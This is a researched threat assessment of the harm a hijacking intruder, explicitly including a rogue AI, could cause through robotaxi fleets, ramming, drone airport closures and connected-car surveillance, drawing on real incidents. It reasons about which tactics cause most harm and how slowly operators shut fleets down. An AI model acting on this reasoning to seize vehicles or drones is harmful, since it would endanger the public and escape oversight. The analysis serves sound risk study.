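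Wuhan residents could order Baidu's robotaxis again in three districts by 3 August, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The restart, which followed a four-month shutdown, was limited to the outskirts. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) found that people in one of these districts could place an order but then waited a long time without getting a car. If the operator of a hijacked fleet likewise suspended service, an attacker might get only one evening's use out of the cars.

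### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Three months before the Wuhan failure, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests that the staff fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

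In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some later accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of stalled cars, but many cars stopped more than once, and ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. After over 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car after the rest, 64 at most, and some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

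Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm, roughly an hour after the requests began to pile up, and resumed them the next day in most areas. The suspension did not clear the streets immediately. The filing *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving self-driving vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The largest number came between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension.

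A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another completely blocked a street that a fire crew needed to reach a burning building, although the first crew had already arrived. At the substation fire, firefighters had to stop and move a robotaxi to make room for more crews. Stalled cars also blocked public transport vehicles in seven incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay. The city believes its records miss many cases because staff were too busy to write everything down.

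The stalled cars also took up the time of people who were not at the scene. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie sent Waymo five text messages about blocked streets in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

It is hard to tell how much of the city's gridlock the robotaxis caused. Waymo blames mainly the dark traffic lights, which would have slowed traffic anyway, and the transport agency agrees that the two effects are difficult to separate. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported that Waymo declined at a March 2026 hearing to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Without those durations, nobody outside the company can properly compare the event with a simulation.

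The event shows that random placement can be a poor assumption. Cars stopped at junctions because the signals were dark, and one vehicle at a junction can obstruct two streets. Vivek and colleagues had left junctions out of their formula because a randomly stalled car would rarely complete a barrier there. Robotaxis also blocked one another, as Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out, so staff might have had to free one car before another could move. A small fleet bunched together can block particular streets much more effectively than the same number of cars scattered at random.

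### What a fleet of this size can block

Neither fleet came close to breaking up a city's street network. In the Manhattan calculation, 2,500 stalled cars left more than 95 per cent of streets open. Even if all 829 Waymo cars had stalled at once, they would have been only a third of that number. The outage area was somewhat smaller than Manhattan, but not by enough to make up for the smaller number of cars. Wuhan's 100 or so cars were spread across a far larger city.

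However, an attacker could do serious harm without reaching the Manhattan threshold. The threshold is the point at which drivers can no longer get from one part of the city to another, but a patient can be harmed if one route is blocked when an ambulance needs it. In San Francisco, a single car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. In one run of the Manhattan calculation, 2,500 randomly stalled cars happened to block more than 70 per cent of the roads in one neighbourhood, while the network as a whole stayed connected.

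These local blockages may become more common as fleets grow. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, said of the power cut, "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem". He and another expert, Missy Cummings, want operators to be required to show that they can handle large-scale failures once their fleets pass a certain size.

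Operators can also remove particular causes of stalling. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo told the March hearing it can now notify its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals need not ask remote staff for help. This would prevent a repeat of the December backlog, but cars can stall for other reasons, as robotaxis with flat batteries did on 4 July 2026. The new channel would also do little against an attacker who controlled the fleet's back end and could send false instructions through it.

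Both failures were easier to clear than a deliberate blockade might be. The operators wanted their cars moved, and nobody aboard was trying to hold the road, unlike the truckers who blockaded Ottawa in 2022. In San Francisco, emergency workers could also get into a stalled robotaxi and drive it away. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) warns that vehicles without manual controls could cause much greater disruption, because crews would have to tow them.

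## Ramming and other deliberate collisions

Stalled cars harm people mainly by delaying ambulances and fire engines, but a moving car can kill directly. There is no public record of a ramming by a remotely hijacked vehicle. The closest evidence comes from attacks by human drivers, which show how much harm one vehicle can do and how soon the attack ends.

### What the casualty records show

The Mineta Transportation Institute, a research centre in California, keeps a database of vehicle-ramming attacks. *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) counts 270 worldwide since 2013. They killed 480 people and injured 2,757, an average of 1.8 deaths and 10.2 injuries per attack.

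Few attacks had a death toll near the average. In Nice on 14 July 2016, one man in a truck killed 86 people, or 18 per cent of all deaths in the dataset. France's 11 other attacks in the period killed two people in total. In the United States, 85 attacks killed 56 people, 14 of them in New Orleans on 1 January 2025. The other 84 attacks killed 42 people, so at least half of them killed nobody.

The number of people injured in these attacks does not closely track the number killed. An attack in Magdeburg, Germany, in December 2024 killed six people and injured nearly 300, while one in Liverpool the following May killed nobody and injured more than 50.

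Jenkins and Butterworth count only attacks on the general public. They leave out attacks on people the driver knew, government staff and other vehicles, along with the rammings at American protests in summer 2020. They had studied 52 of those protest incidents separately and judged 19 clearly malicious, but found the drivers mostly wanted to frighten marchers and very rarely tried to kill them. Many minor rammings also get little press coverage, so the true average toll is probably lower than 1.8 deaths.

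The deadliest attacks also distort the trend. Between November 2024 and July 2025 the researchers recorded 27 attacks and 76 deaths. A single attack in Guangdong, China, caused just over half of the deaths. According to Mineta Transportation Institute's *Rising Vehicle Ramming Threats Pose Ongoing Continuing Risk, New Report Warns* (2025), deaths per attack have risen only slightly. Jenkins thinks this is probably because public events are better protected and there has not been another attack like the one in Nice, though he says that could change overnight.

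### How long the attacks last

Individual cases suggest that most attacks end within minutes, though Jenkins and Butterworth do not tabulate durations. The Nice attack lasted about five minutes, until police killed the driver in a shootout. In New Orleans the driver crashed after about two minutes, got out and fired at police, who shot him dead. An attack on the French island of Oléron in November 2025 lasted longer, about 35 minutes, and injured five people but killed none before police arrested the driver.

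Of the 350 attackers in the full database, which goes back to 1964, 96 (about 27 per cent) died. Others were arrested at the scene, as in Caen in August 2026, or got away for a time. The Express Tribune's *Vehicle mows down crowd at Berlin Pride festival, killing one* (2026) reported that police had identified a suspect but were still looking for him.

An attacker would probably control an empty vehicle for just as short a time. A violent collision often damages the steering, wheels or cooling system, and the vehicle may get stuck against a wall or another car. Many cars also cut off the fuel pump or high-voltage battery automatically after a severe crash. An attacker could therefore expect to ram with most hijacked vehicles only once.

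The effects of a ramming last far longer than the ramming itself. ABC News' *Car rams pedestrians in northern France, killing 1 and injuring 10* (2026) gave an early toll of one death and 10 injuries in Caen, but the number of deaths had risen to two by later that day, according to The Express Tribune's *2 killed, 10 injured when driver deliberately plows into pedestrians* (2026). A man injured in a truck attack in Berlin in December 2016 died nearly five years later, in 2021. Survivors may live with disabilities, and cities keep paying for barriers and extra policing.

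Jenkins and Butterworth find that rammings occur in clusters, apparently because one attacker inspires the next. If an attack with a hijacked vehicle also inspired others, human imitators might continue the violence after the AI had lost access.

### A deterrent that does not reach a remote attacker

Most people in rich countries can get a vehicle, so Jenkins and Butterworth ask why there are not more ramming attacks. They compare rammings with airline hijackings and count 303 hijackings between 1968 and 1972. None of the 225 hijackers in the first two years died, but 21 of 120 did in 1972, and hijackings then declined steeply. Fear of death was only part of the reason, because American airports also began screening every passenger in January 1973. A ramming attacker is even more likely to die than the hijackers of 1972 were, and one who survives can expect a long prison sentence.

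An AI controlling a car over a network would face neither risk. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about human criminals, who might use hijacked robots to reduce their own risk of injury or identification. The number of past rammings is therefore a poor guide to how often a remote attacker would be willing to attempt one.

Shooting or arresting the driver ended several of the attacks described above. If the car were empty, police would have to disable it or get its operator to stop it.

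### Impact energy, and why drones are different

The energy of a moving object is

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. A 2,000 kg car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) carries 225,000 joules, or 225 kJ. A 1 kg drone at the same speed carries about 0.1 kJ, some 2,000 times less. To match the car, the drone would have to fly at about 670 metres per second, roughly twice the speed of sound.

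The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference for a single victim, because a car that hits a pedestrian keeps most of its energy, whereas a drone may give up nearly all of its own. A 1 kg drone could badly injure someone it struck on the head. Unlike a car, though, it could hardly injure several people in succession or damage a building.

Because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, even late braking helps a great deal. A car that brakes hard from 15 metres per second, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, stops after 16 metres. By about 12 metres, it has halved its speed and lost three-quarters of its energy.

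Drones do most of their damage in war by carrying explosives, which a hijacked delivery or survey drone would not have. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of 1 June 2025 shows how much human work it takes to turn civilian-looking machines into weapons. Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia, moved them in ordinary-looking trucks and used them to attack bombers at air bases. Ukraine said the drones hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed.

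President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation took more than 18 months to prepare and that each drone had its own operator. Other people had to obtain the drones, arm them, get them across a border and drive them thousands of kilometres. Ukraine owned and supplied the drones, so this was not a hijacking. An attacker with only network access could not have done the physical work, although it might have found people to do some of it, since several of the truck drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying.

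### Whether many vehicles at once would change the picture

A human attacker can drive only one vehicle, but an intruder in a fleet's back end might command hundreds. If 100 vehicles each caused the average number of deaths in Jenkins and Butterworth's dataset, they would kill 180 people, about twice as many as died in the Nice attack.

The American advocacy group Consumer Watchdog gave a much higher estimate in 2019, warning that a fleet-wide hack at rush hour in major US cities could kill about 3,000 people, roughly as many as die on American roads in a month. SecurityWeek noted that the group did not name the car-industry technologists and engineers it said it had consulted, so the figure is hard to check. At 1.8 deaths per vehicle, killing that many people would take nearly 1,700 vehicles, more than half the number Waymo recalled in December 2025. The comparison is loose because Consumer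 Watchdog was considering ordinary connected cars, and many of the dead might be their occupants.

RAND research gives good reasons to prepare for a mass hijacking, but it neither estimates nor provides evidence of how many people one would kill. Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* that the prospect of tens of thousands of cars "running amok" should give policymakers pause even if it is unlikely. They were studying who would have to pay for the damage, and they invented scenarios by extending real hacks and accidents. The large-scale attack that Vermeer and colleagues imagine is also hypothetical.

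Multiplying the average toll by the number of hijacked vehicles probably overestimates the total. The average comes from drivers who could see where they were going and had full control of their vehicles. Few hijacked vehicles would give an intruder both that view and that control, since most connected cars cannot be driven remotely and a robotaxi's software brakes for pedestrians.

Ordinary vehicles increasingly have some protection of this kind. The European Union has required automatic emergency braking in newly sold cars since July 2024. In the 2016 Berlin attack, which killed 12 people, such a system stopped the truck and probably saved lives, but only after the truck had hit many people. Drivers can override many of these systems, and an intruder with deep enough access might be able to switch them off. Nobody has publicly shown that an intruder could do this across a whole fleet.

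Shutting down the fleet might come too late to prevent the first collisions. Waymo took about an hour to suspend rides during the San Francisco power cut, whereas the attack in Nice lasted five minutes. Staff would presumably react faster to deliberate collisions than to a backlog, but if the vehicles were all used at once, much of the harm might be done before anyone understood what was happening. An automatic safeguard inside each car could respond in time, unless the intruder had disabled it too.

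Hijacking many cars at once could make the first few minutes far deadlier than any ramming by a single driver, without giving the attacker much more time. A shutdown would be much more effective at preventing a second attack than at stopping the first, and the operator would have strong reason to keep its remaining cars off the road. Winkelman and colleagues expect courts to ask whether a company already knew that someone had exploited a weakness, so a company that kept running its cars after one attack would risk heavy liability for the next. They also warn that claims from a large attack could exceed what insurers can pay and leave some victims without compensation.

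Regulators have grounded a fleet over much less than a deliberate attack. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, hit and dragged a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. She survived. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later, partly because, the state said, the company had withheld information about the crash. Cruise then halted its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

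## Closing airports with drones

A drone too light to do much damage in a collision can still close an airport, because air traffic controllers stop flights when they think a drone may be near a runway. The evidence comes mainly from closures between 2018 and 2026. Most had no identified culprit, some may have involved no drone, and investigators have not publicly linked any of them to a hijacked drone.

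### Gatwick, 19 to 21 December 2018

Shortly after 9 pm on 19 December 2018, a security officer waiting at a bus stop at London's Gatwick Airport reported two drones, one above a vehicle and the other above the perimeter fence. Gatwick immediately closed its only runway. Six more reports came in within half an hour, five from police officers, and by midnight airlines had cancelled 58 flights.

Reports continued about once an hour until 9 am. The airport prepared to reopen several times on 20 December, but each time somebody reported another drone. Police began to suspect that the operator was following the airport's radar or communications. Five other police forces sent officers, and the military brought in counter-drone equipment.

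The runway reopened with limited capacity at about 6 am on 21 December. Another suspected sighting closed it for 53 minutes at 5:30 that afternoon. Delays continued into 22 December because crews and aircraft were in the wrong places.

Gatwick reopened on the third day, nearly 33 hours after it first closed. Calder (2023) uses this figure in *Five years on from Gatwick drone disruption, what happened*, while the BBC's *Gatwick Airport drone attack* gives 30 hours, probably a looser count. Calder writes that airlines cancelled more than 1,000 flights, whereas the BBC's total of about 1,000 includes delayed ones. Most accounts say 140,000 passengers were affected, but Calder says 150,000.

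EasyJet said the closure cost it £15 million in lost revenue and care for stranded customers. *Gatwick’s December Drone Closure Cost Airlines $64.5 million* (Detrick, 2019) reports that the Independent newspaper extrapolated from this to an often-repeated £50 million for all airlines. EasyJet had 82,000 of the 140,000 passengers, so it lost about £183 on each. At that rate, the total would be only £26 million. For the total to reach £50 million, the other airlines must have lost about £600 per passenger. Long-haul passengers cost more to rebook and accommodate, but the £50 million is a rough estimate.

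### Whether there was a drone at all

Sussex Police concluded in September 2019 that the incident was a deliberate crime. They had received 129 reports of drone activity, 109 of them from witnesses they considered credible, including a pilot and airport police. They grouped the sightings into 12 occasions, and witnesses described two drones flying at once on six of them. The police believed that whoever was responsible knew the airport in detail.

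The investigation never identified that person. Police arrested a couple who lived nearby, released them without charge and later paid them £200,000. Police also ruled out 96 other "people of interest". Some specialists found the official account unsatisfactory, including Reeves (2019) in *Gatwick drone-incident police report raises more questions than it answers*.

Sceptics point out that nobody gave the police a photograph or video of a drone, although the airport was full of people with phones. The police air service searched the area, and its records for 19 to 31 December contain no drone sightings. Brendan Schulman, a former executive of the drone manufacturer DJI, said in 2021 that there had clearly been no drone. The journalist Samira Shackle suggested that alarmed people had attributed a sinister cause to things that had been there all along.

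Four days after the first report, a senior detective said that there might never have been a drone. The chief constable contradicted this the next day but admitted that some witnesses might have seen the police's own drones (Creedy 2018, *Damaged drones ruled out of Gatwick inquiry*).

The number of witnesses is weaker evidence of drones than it seems, because everyone at the airport was looking for drones after the first report. The lack of photographs doesn't rule drones out, since a small drone is hard to photograph at night. A drone may have flown on the first evening, but many of the later sightings were probably of something else.

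### Why caution sets the length of a closure

Even if every sighting that the police accepted was real, drones were present for only a small part of the 33 hours that the runway was shut. The 12 occasions lasted between 7 and 45 minutes each, for a total of about 2 to 8.5 hours.

The airport stayed closed between reports because controllers could not tell whether the drone had gone. One person can report a drone in seconds, but confirming that there are none near a large airport is much harder, especially at night and without suitable sensors. Hourly reports will keep an airport closed if it waits for two quiet hours before reopening, but it can reopen between reports if it can check each one within minutes.

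Controllers accept many false alarms because ignoring a real drone could kill hundreds of people. Calder explains that a drone hitting a wing would probably damage an airliner without endangering it. The greater worry is that an engine might suck in the drone's metal parts and lithium battery and throw out debris that damages the aircraft. Pilots also fear a drone hitting a windscreen or a helicopter rotor.

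A hijacker could therefore get a long effect time from a short control time with almost no force. But the closure depends on other people's decisions, unlike a truck across a road, which stops traffic whatever the police believe. Controllers can reopen a runway as soon as they have better information or decide to accept more risk.

### Copenhagen, Munich and Brussels in late 2025

On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport closed for four hours after reports of two or three large drones, and Oslo's airport closed for three hours the same night, according to a Reuters report carried by Virgin Radio Dubai. Officials estimated the closures affected 20,000 passengers. Danish police attributed the flights to a "capable operator". Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the incident the most serious attack yet on Denmark's critical infrastructure.

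After nine months the police closed the case without a suspect. They could neither confirm nor rule out drone activity around the airport, according to Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026) in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*. A post on the sceptics' forum Metabunk, in *Copenhagen airport closure due to reported drone activity*, links this caution to two unexplained radar tracks, but a forum post is weak evidence.

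The first witness was an airport employee who had never seen a drone in person. According to sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn't* (2026), police concluded that the large light in her colleague's video was a training plane and that the small, darting one was a reflection inside the camera lens. Another employee reported a drone later that evening, and police told him he had seen the helicopter they had sent to look for drones. As at Gatwick, the search probably produced new sightings.

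The Danish armed forces had a similar problem at their own bases. Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), an evaluation by Denmark's defence command, counts nearly 200 reports from military units in the two weeks after the Copenhagen closure. It concludes that several involved real drones and that others very probably did not. Reports increased as the forces posted extra soldiers to watch the sky. For the first week, every report carried the heading "drone incident", even if nobody had checked it. On 30 September the forces began using a new method to judge whether an observer had seen a drone.

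A mistaken sighting can be dangerous if somebody shoots. On 28 September, soldiers at the Borris training area fired 43 rounds at a suspected drone. sUAS News describes reports that they had probably shot at a Norwegian airliner, but the Danish Defence Command (Forsvarskommandoen) considers this unlikely because it found no relevant flights overhead at the time. At Copenhagen, officials had decided not to shoot because the airport was full of passengers and planes (Associated Press, *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours*, 2025).

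Drone sightings closed Munich Airport on two consecutive nights in October. On the first night, controllers restricted traffic from 10:18 pm, according to TravelMole's *After Copenhagen, drones forced Munich airport to close all night long* (2025). Seventeen flights could not leave, which stranded nearly 3,000 passengers, and another 15 had to land elsewhere. Flights resumed at 5 am. The second disruption lasted longer, from 9:30 pm until the airport began to reopen at 7 am, according to Al Jazeera's *Munich airport resumes operations after more drone sightings halted flights* (2025).

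These hours overstate the loss because Munich schedules few flights between midnight and 5 am. But the disruption outlasted the closure. Munich Airport (2025) said airlines cancelled about 170 of the more than 1,000 flights planned for the following day.

Police helicopters searched on the first night and found no sign of drones, a federal police spokesperson told Fortune (2025). Bavaria's interior ministry later declined to tell a member of the state parliament how many drones had been at the airport on either night. *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 29.10.2025* (Bayerischer Landtag, 2025) gives the ministry's explanation that several people might have reported the same object or mistaken other aircraft for drones. The state police had used a detection device at the airport, but the ministry said in another answer published by the Landtag that intervention had not been possible.

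When drone reports stopped flights at Brussels Airport on 4 November 2025, controllers sent arriving planes to Liège, until people reported drones there too. The Brussels Times (2025) reported that Liège reopened briefly at about 9:30 pm before closing again. Both airports were shut for several hours, and about 500 passengers spent the night at Brussels Airport, according to Daily Sabah's *Belgium probes suspicious drones near Brussels, Liege airports* (2025). The closures caused about 40 more cancellations the next morning.

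The Belgian federal police had an anti-drone team of around 30 officers with detection antennas, jammers and net launchers, but nobody called it to Brussels Airport (*Belgium has an anti-drone unit, but it was 'not contacted'*, The Brussels Times, 2025). By December, Belgium was criminally investigating 17 unexplained drone sightings at airports, military sites and nuclear power plants, according to Rostampour's *Drone Incursions in Belgium Spark Probes, NATO-EU Response* (2025).

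### Closures in 2026

Several closures in 2026 were much shorter. Munich Airport stopped flights for about an hour on 30 May (DPA, 2026, *Munich Airport briefly halts flights after suspected drone sighting*). In August, Málaga Airport in Spain suspended landings for about 50 minutes (Miranda, 2026, *Malaga Airport diverts several flights due to unidentified drone*). Reagan National Airport, near Washington, stopped flights for about 20 minutes in September (Cooper, 2026, *Flights stopped at Washington, DC, area airport as unauthorized drone appears*).

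Luxembourg's only international airport closed for several hours on the evening of 18 September, according to Meduza's *Luxembourg’s only airport halted flights for hours after ‘unauthorized drones’ were detected* (2026). The airport said that drones had been near it and directly over its grounds. Luxair, the national airline, said that 17 inbound flights had to land elsewhere and that the disruption affected more than 1,800 passengers. The prime minister said it was too early to tell where the drones had come from. The airport closed again three days later, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Airport Closes Again Following Drone Sightings* (2026).

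Drone sightings by pilots can also go unconfirmed. Nuremberg Airport suspended flights on 13 October after three pilots reported a suspected drone, but a police helicopter did not find it (Pandey, 2026, *Germany Airport Shuts Down After Three Pilots Spot Suspected Drone Near Runway*).

### When the drone is real

Small drones can damage aircraft in flight, as controllers fear. On 9 January 2025, Peter Akemann launched a small DJI drone from the roof of a car park and flew it more than 1.5 miles towards the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, until he lost sight of it. It hit a Super Scooper, a Canadian plane that was dropping water on the fire. The impact made a six-inch hole in the front of the left wing and damaged the structure inside, according to AIN (2025). The plane landed safely.

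AIN reports that the plane was out of service for "at least three days", and Firehouse's *Pilot of Drone that Hit 'Super Scooper' over Palisades, CA, Wildfire* says about five. Four days is probably the best figure, because Courthouse News reports that a judge ordered Akemann to pay $147,000 for the repairs and the rent that Los Angeles County paid for the plane during four days on the ground.

The drone, a DJI Mini 3 Pro, weighs only about 250 grams. At 15 metres per second it carries about 28 joules, but in a collision with a plane, the plane's speed matters more. If the Super Scooper was flying at 70 metres per second (about 250 km/h) and the drone was hovering, the impact energy relative to the plane was

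½ × 0.25 × 70² ≈ 610 joules

or about 22 times as much. A drone that would be a poor weapon on the ground can therefore put an aircraft out of action for days after a flight of a few minutes. Nobody had hijacked this one, and Akemann had no intention of hitting anything.

A drone attack at Leipzig/Halle Airport in Germany in August 2026 was deliberate. Staff found a drone carrying explosives and a detonator beside a Ukrainian transport plane loaded with ammunition. *Armed drone found at Leipzig Airport* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, says the device probably failed to explode because the detonator was faulty. At around the same time, a DHL cargo plane approaching the airport collided with a second drone. According to an early report, RTL's *Drohne mit verdächtigem Paket löst Alarm aus* (2026), the collision happened shortly after the airport had stopped flights.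 Closing an airport cannot immediately protect planes already in the air.

On 1 September, Germany formally accused Russia of attempted sabotage, which Russia denies. Someone had to fit the explosives by hand, as in Operation Spiderweb.

### Whether repeated sightings would keep working

Some airports have become better at limiting the disruption. A few weeks after Gatwick's long closure, a drone sighting at Heathrow stopped flights for an hour. In May 2023, Gatwick diverted 12 flights because of another suspected drone, but the disruption lasted less than an hour.

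Munich allows a closer comparison. Two weeks after its overnight closures, drone reports closed the airport twice in one evening, for about half an hour each time. Only three flights diverted and airlines cancelled one, according to Associated Press' *Germany’s Munich Airport temporarily closed following drone reports, but nothing found* (2025). The closure the following May was also brief. The comparison is rough because the reports came at different times of day and may not have been equally convincing. Luxembourg's second closure suggests that three days is too short for an airport to solve the problem.

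Most drone sightings in Germany do not close an airport. Airports, pilots and others reported 118 incidents in 2024, nine of which suspended flights, according to heise online's *DLR investigates drone incidents at German airports*. The total rose to 226 in 2025, and DLR, the German Aerospace Center, classed 116 of these as relevant. The Insider's *Disruptions from unidentified drones cost German aviation industry close to €160 million* describes all 116 as full or partial closures. A partial closure may affect only one runway, so full closures did not necessarily rise from nine to 116.

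Drone sightings suspended flights in Bavaria 14 times, across three airports, between the start of 2025 and mid-June 2026, according to Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 17.06.2026* (2026). That averages less than once a month for the whole state.

Silicon Saxony's *DLR* (2026) summarises the German Aerospace Center's estimate that drone incidents cost German aviation at least €60 million in 2025, or up to €160 million with knock-on delays and possibly related cancellations. Shortening closures reduces these costs disproportionately, because costs jump when long or repeated disruptions use up airlines' spare crews, aircraft and schedule time. Large airports can often keep some runways open, but regional airports usually have only one and must stop all flights.

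Better sensors should prevent many closures caused by mistaking planes, reflections and police helicopters for drones. A hijacked drone would be real, so controllers could not safely ignore it, but sensors could show them when it had left. The closure could then last little longer than the flight, which for a typical small drone is well under an hour on one battery. An attacker with many drones could try again, but each flight would give police another chance to capture one and trace it to its owner, who could reveal that it had been hijacked.

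Governments can also temporarily ban civilian drone flights, as Denmark did after the September 2025 closures (Szymański, 2025, *Drones over Denmark*). A ban would not stop an intruder from launching drones from automated docks, but it would keep law-abiding owners from flying other drones that could be hijacked. It would also make any drone that did appear more suspicious.

Equipment is arriving slowly. Germany chose eight major airports for counter-drone systems, but OSW reported that only Frankfurt's was complete by August 2026. Responsibility is also divided between state police, federal police and the armed forces. For now, many airports will have to rely on witnesses, and a run of sightings could still shut one for a night.

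Gartzke's "use and lose" therefore applies only partly to this tactic. Each closure gives airports a reason to improve their sensors and procedures, but no improvement can make controllers certain that the sky is empty. At well-equipped airports, repeated sightings would probably cause only short interruptions, and a closure as long as Gatwick's now looks unlikely. But controllers are unlikely to ignore drone reports altogether, particularly after Leipzig, where one of the drones carried a bomb.

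## Watching and tracking people through vehicles and drones

An intruder who only reads what vehicles and drones record may go unnoticed for months, whereas a blocked road, a ramming or a closed airport is noticed quickly. The best evidence about this kind of spying comes from one large accidental exposure of location data and from researchers who tested individual cars. There is no public record of anyone using a hacked fleet to watch a population, although successful spying would rarely become public.

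### What the machines record and where the data goes

Connected cars regularly send the manufacturer's servers their position and details such as battery level, mileage and warning lights. Many newer cars also have outside cameras for driver assistance, a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention, and microphones for calls and voice commands. Most video stays in the car because sending it would use a lot of mobile data, but manufacturers collect some. In 2023 Reuters reported that Tesla employees had privately shared images, some highly invasive, from customers' cars.

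A robotaxi needs cameras pointing in every direction to drive, and usually has others in the cabin so that staff can check on passengers. Its operator also knows who booked each ride and where it started and ended. American police have used search warrants to obtain robotaxi footage, so operators evidently keep some of it. In testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Miller (2026) said connected cars can provide an "extraordinarily detailed and regularly updated picture of America's streets."

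Most consumer drones save video on a memory card and send live video by radio to the owner's controller, so the manufacturer's servers may hold little of it. Drones that police forces and companies keep in docks are more exposed because they send live video to staff over a network.

An intruder who reads the data stored in a car gets one driver's history at a time, whereas a back end may hold the histories of a whole fleet. NVD's *CVE-2025-7020 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a flaw in cars made by BYD, a Chinese manufacturer. Anyone with physical access to an affected car could read location and personal data in its infotainment logs. BYD had introduced the flaw in a patch for an earlier one. *Driving Blind*, by the security company PlaxidityX, describes recovering a year of one BYD driver's movements, accurate to about a block.

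### The Volkswagen exposure

In late 2024 Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, learned that it had exposed the movements of about 800,000 electric cars to anyone on the internet who knew where to look. The Chaos Computer Club, a European hackers' association, heard about it from a whistleblower and told Cariad on 26 November, according to Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks*.

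Flüpke and Kreil presented the findings at the club's annual congress in *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is"), counting 807,357 affected cars from Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Škoda. Cariad had stored coordinates to six decimal places (about 10 centimetres) for 468,721 of them, and to one decimal place (about 10 kilometres) for the other 338,636. A car's satellite receiver is normally accurate only to a few metres, so the ten-centimetre accuracy that heise online's *Stored in the cloud* reports for some positions is probably overstated. A few metres is still enough to suggest which house a car is parked outside.

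The files contained about 893 million positions, which Flüpke and Kreil chart from October 2022 to September 2024. That is an average of about 1,100 per car, too few to record every journey continuously. TechRadar's *Over 800,000 electric car owners and drivers may have had private info* reports that the mayor of a small German town found her Volkswagen had recorded its precise position each time she switched it off. The data therefore probably showed mainly where and when people parked.

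Flüpke and Kreil could work out from parking locations where a person lived, worked, shopped and played tennis, and where they took their children to school. They could also see who visited a brothel, an embassy or a newsroom, and which cars belonged to people working at Germany's foreign intelligence service. CyberInsider reports that the data included 35 electric Hamburg police cars. Motor1 describes one man's trips to his father's retirement home and to the barracks where he worked.

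The exposed files also included more than 600,000 user records with names and email addresses, some with phone numbers, dates of birth or home addresses. Anyone who could match a user record to a car would know whose movements the data showed.

The error dated from the summer of 2024, according to Digital Trends, so the data was exposed for several months. Cariad fixed the error on the day the club reported it, but Flüpke and Kreil say the company at first forgot to disable one of the compromised passwords. According to heise online, Cariad said it had no indication that anyone other than the club had gained access, although the analysis was not yet complete. This is only moderately reassuring, because the company had learned of the exposure from outsiders.

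Cariad said that the exposure had not affected any vehicles, and nobody could have used these files to move a car. But the files could reveal far more than a single hijacked car could, because someone with a fleet's records can compare hundreds of thousands of drivers and find, for instance, everyone who regularly parks at the same office. According to OSW, Chinese regulators warn that data from millions of vehicles could reveal traffic around military units or allow mass facial recognition of passers-by.

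### The BYD Shark 6

Software in a car can capture conversations inside it. In a September 2026 demonstration by the Australian television programme Four Corners, a researcher from the security company Fortify Labs listened through the cabin microphones of a BYD Shark 6, a plug-in hybrid pickup, and operated its door locks. The software could also track the truck's location live.

According to Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026), the company owned the truck it tested and needed physical access to install its software, which then worked remotely. Paganini (2026), in *A BYD Shark 6 Hack Shows the Risks of Connected Cars*, described the truck as remotely hacked. Fortify Labs' task was to simulate a manufacturer's access to its own cars, and it never touched BYD's servers. The demonstration is therefore good evidence of what software in a Shark 6 could collect, but no evidence that an outsider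 could install it on thousands of trucks.

The Fortify Labs researchers did not reach the truck's cameras. They credit BYD with separating the truck's systems well, but they did not try to gain deeper access, so nobody knows how well the separation would withstand a determined intruder.

According to Carscoops' *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026), BYD said that someone in the truck had to accept an on-screen request before the software could use the microphone or location. The company also said that switching off the headlights and starting the wipers, which the programme had shown too, required a connection to the truck's wiring. Fortify Labs confirms that the wiring connection was needed.

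The on-screen request might alert a driver to unfamiliar software, but it offers little protection from someone who has the keys, such as an abusive partner. Fortify Labs withheld its method for fear of helping stalkers and abusers. A manufacturer, or an intruder with the same power to change a car's software, might be able to bypass the request.

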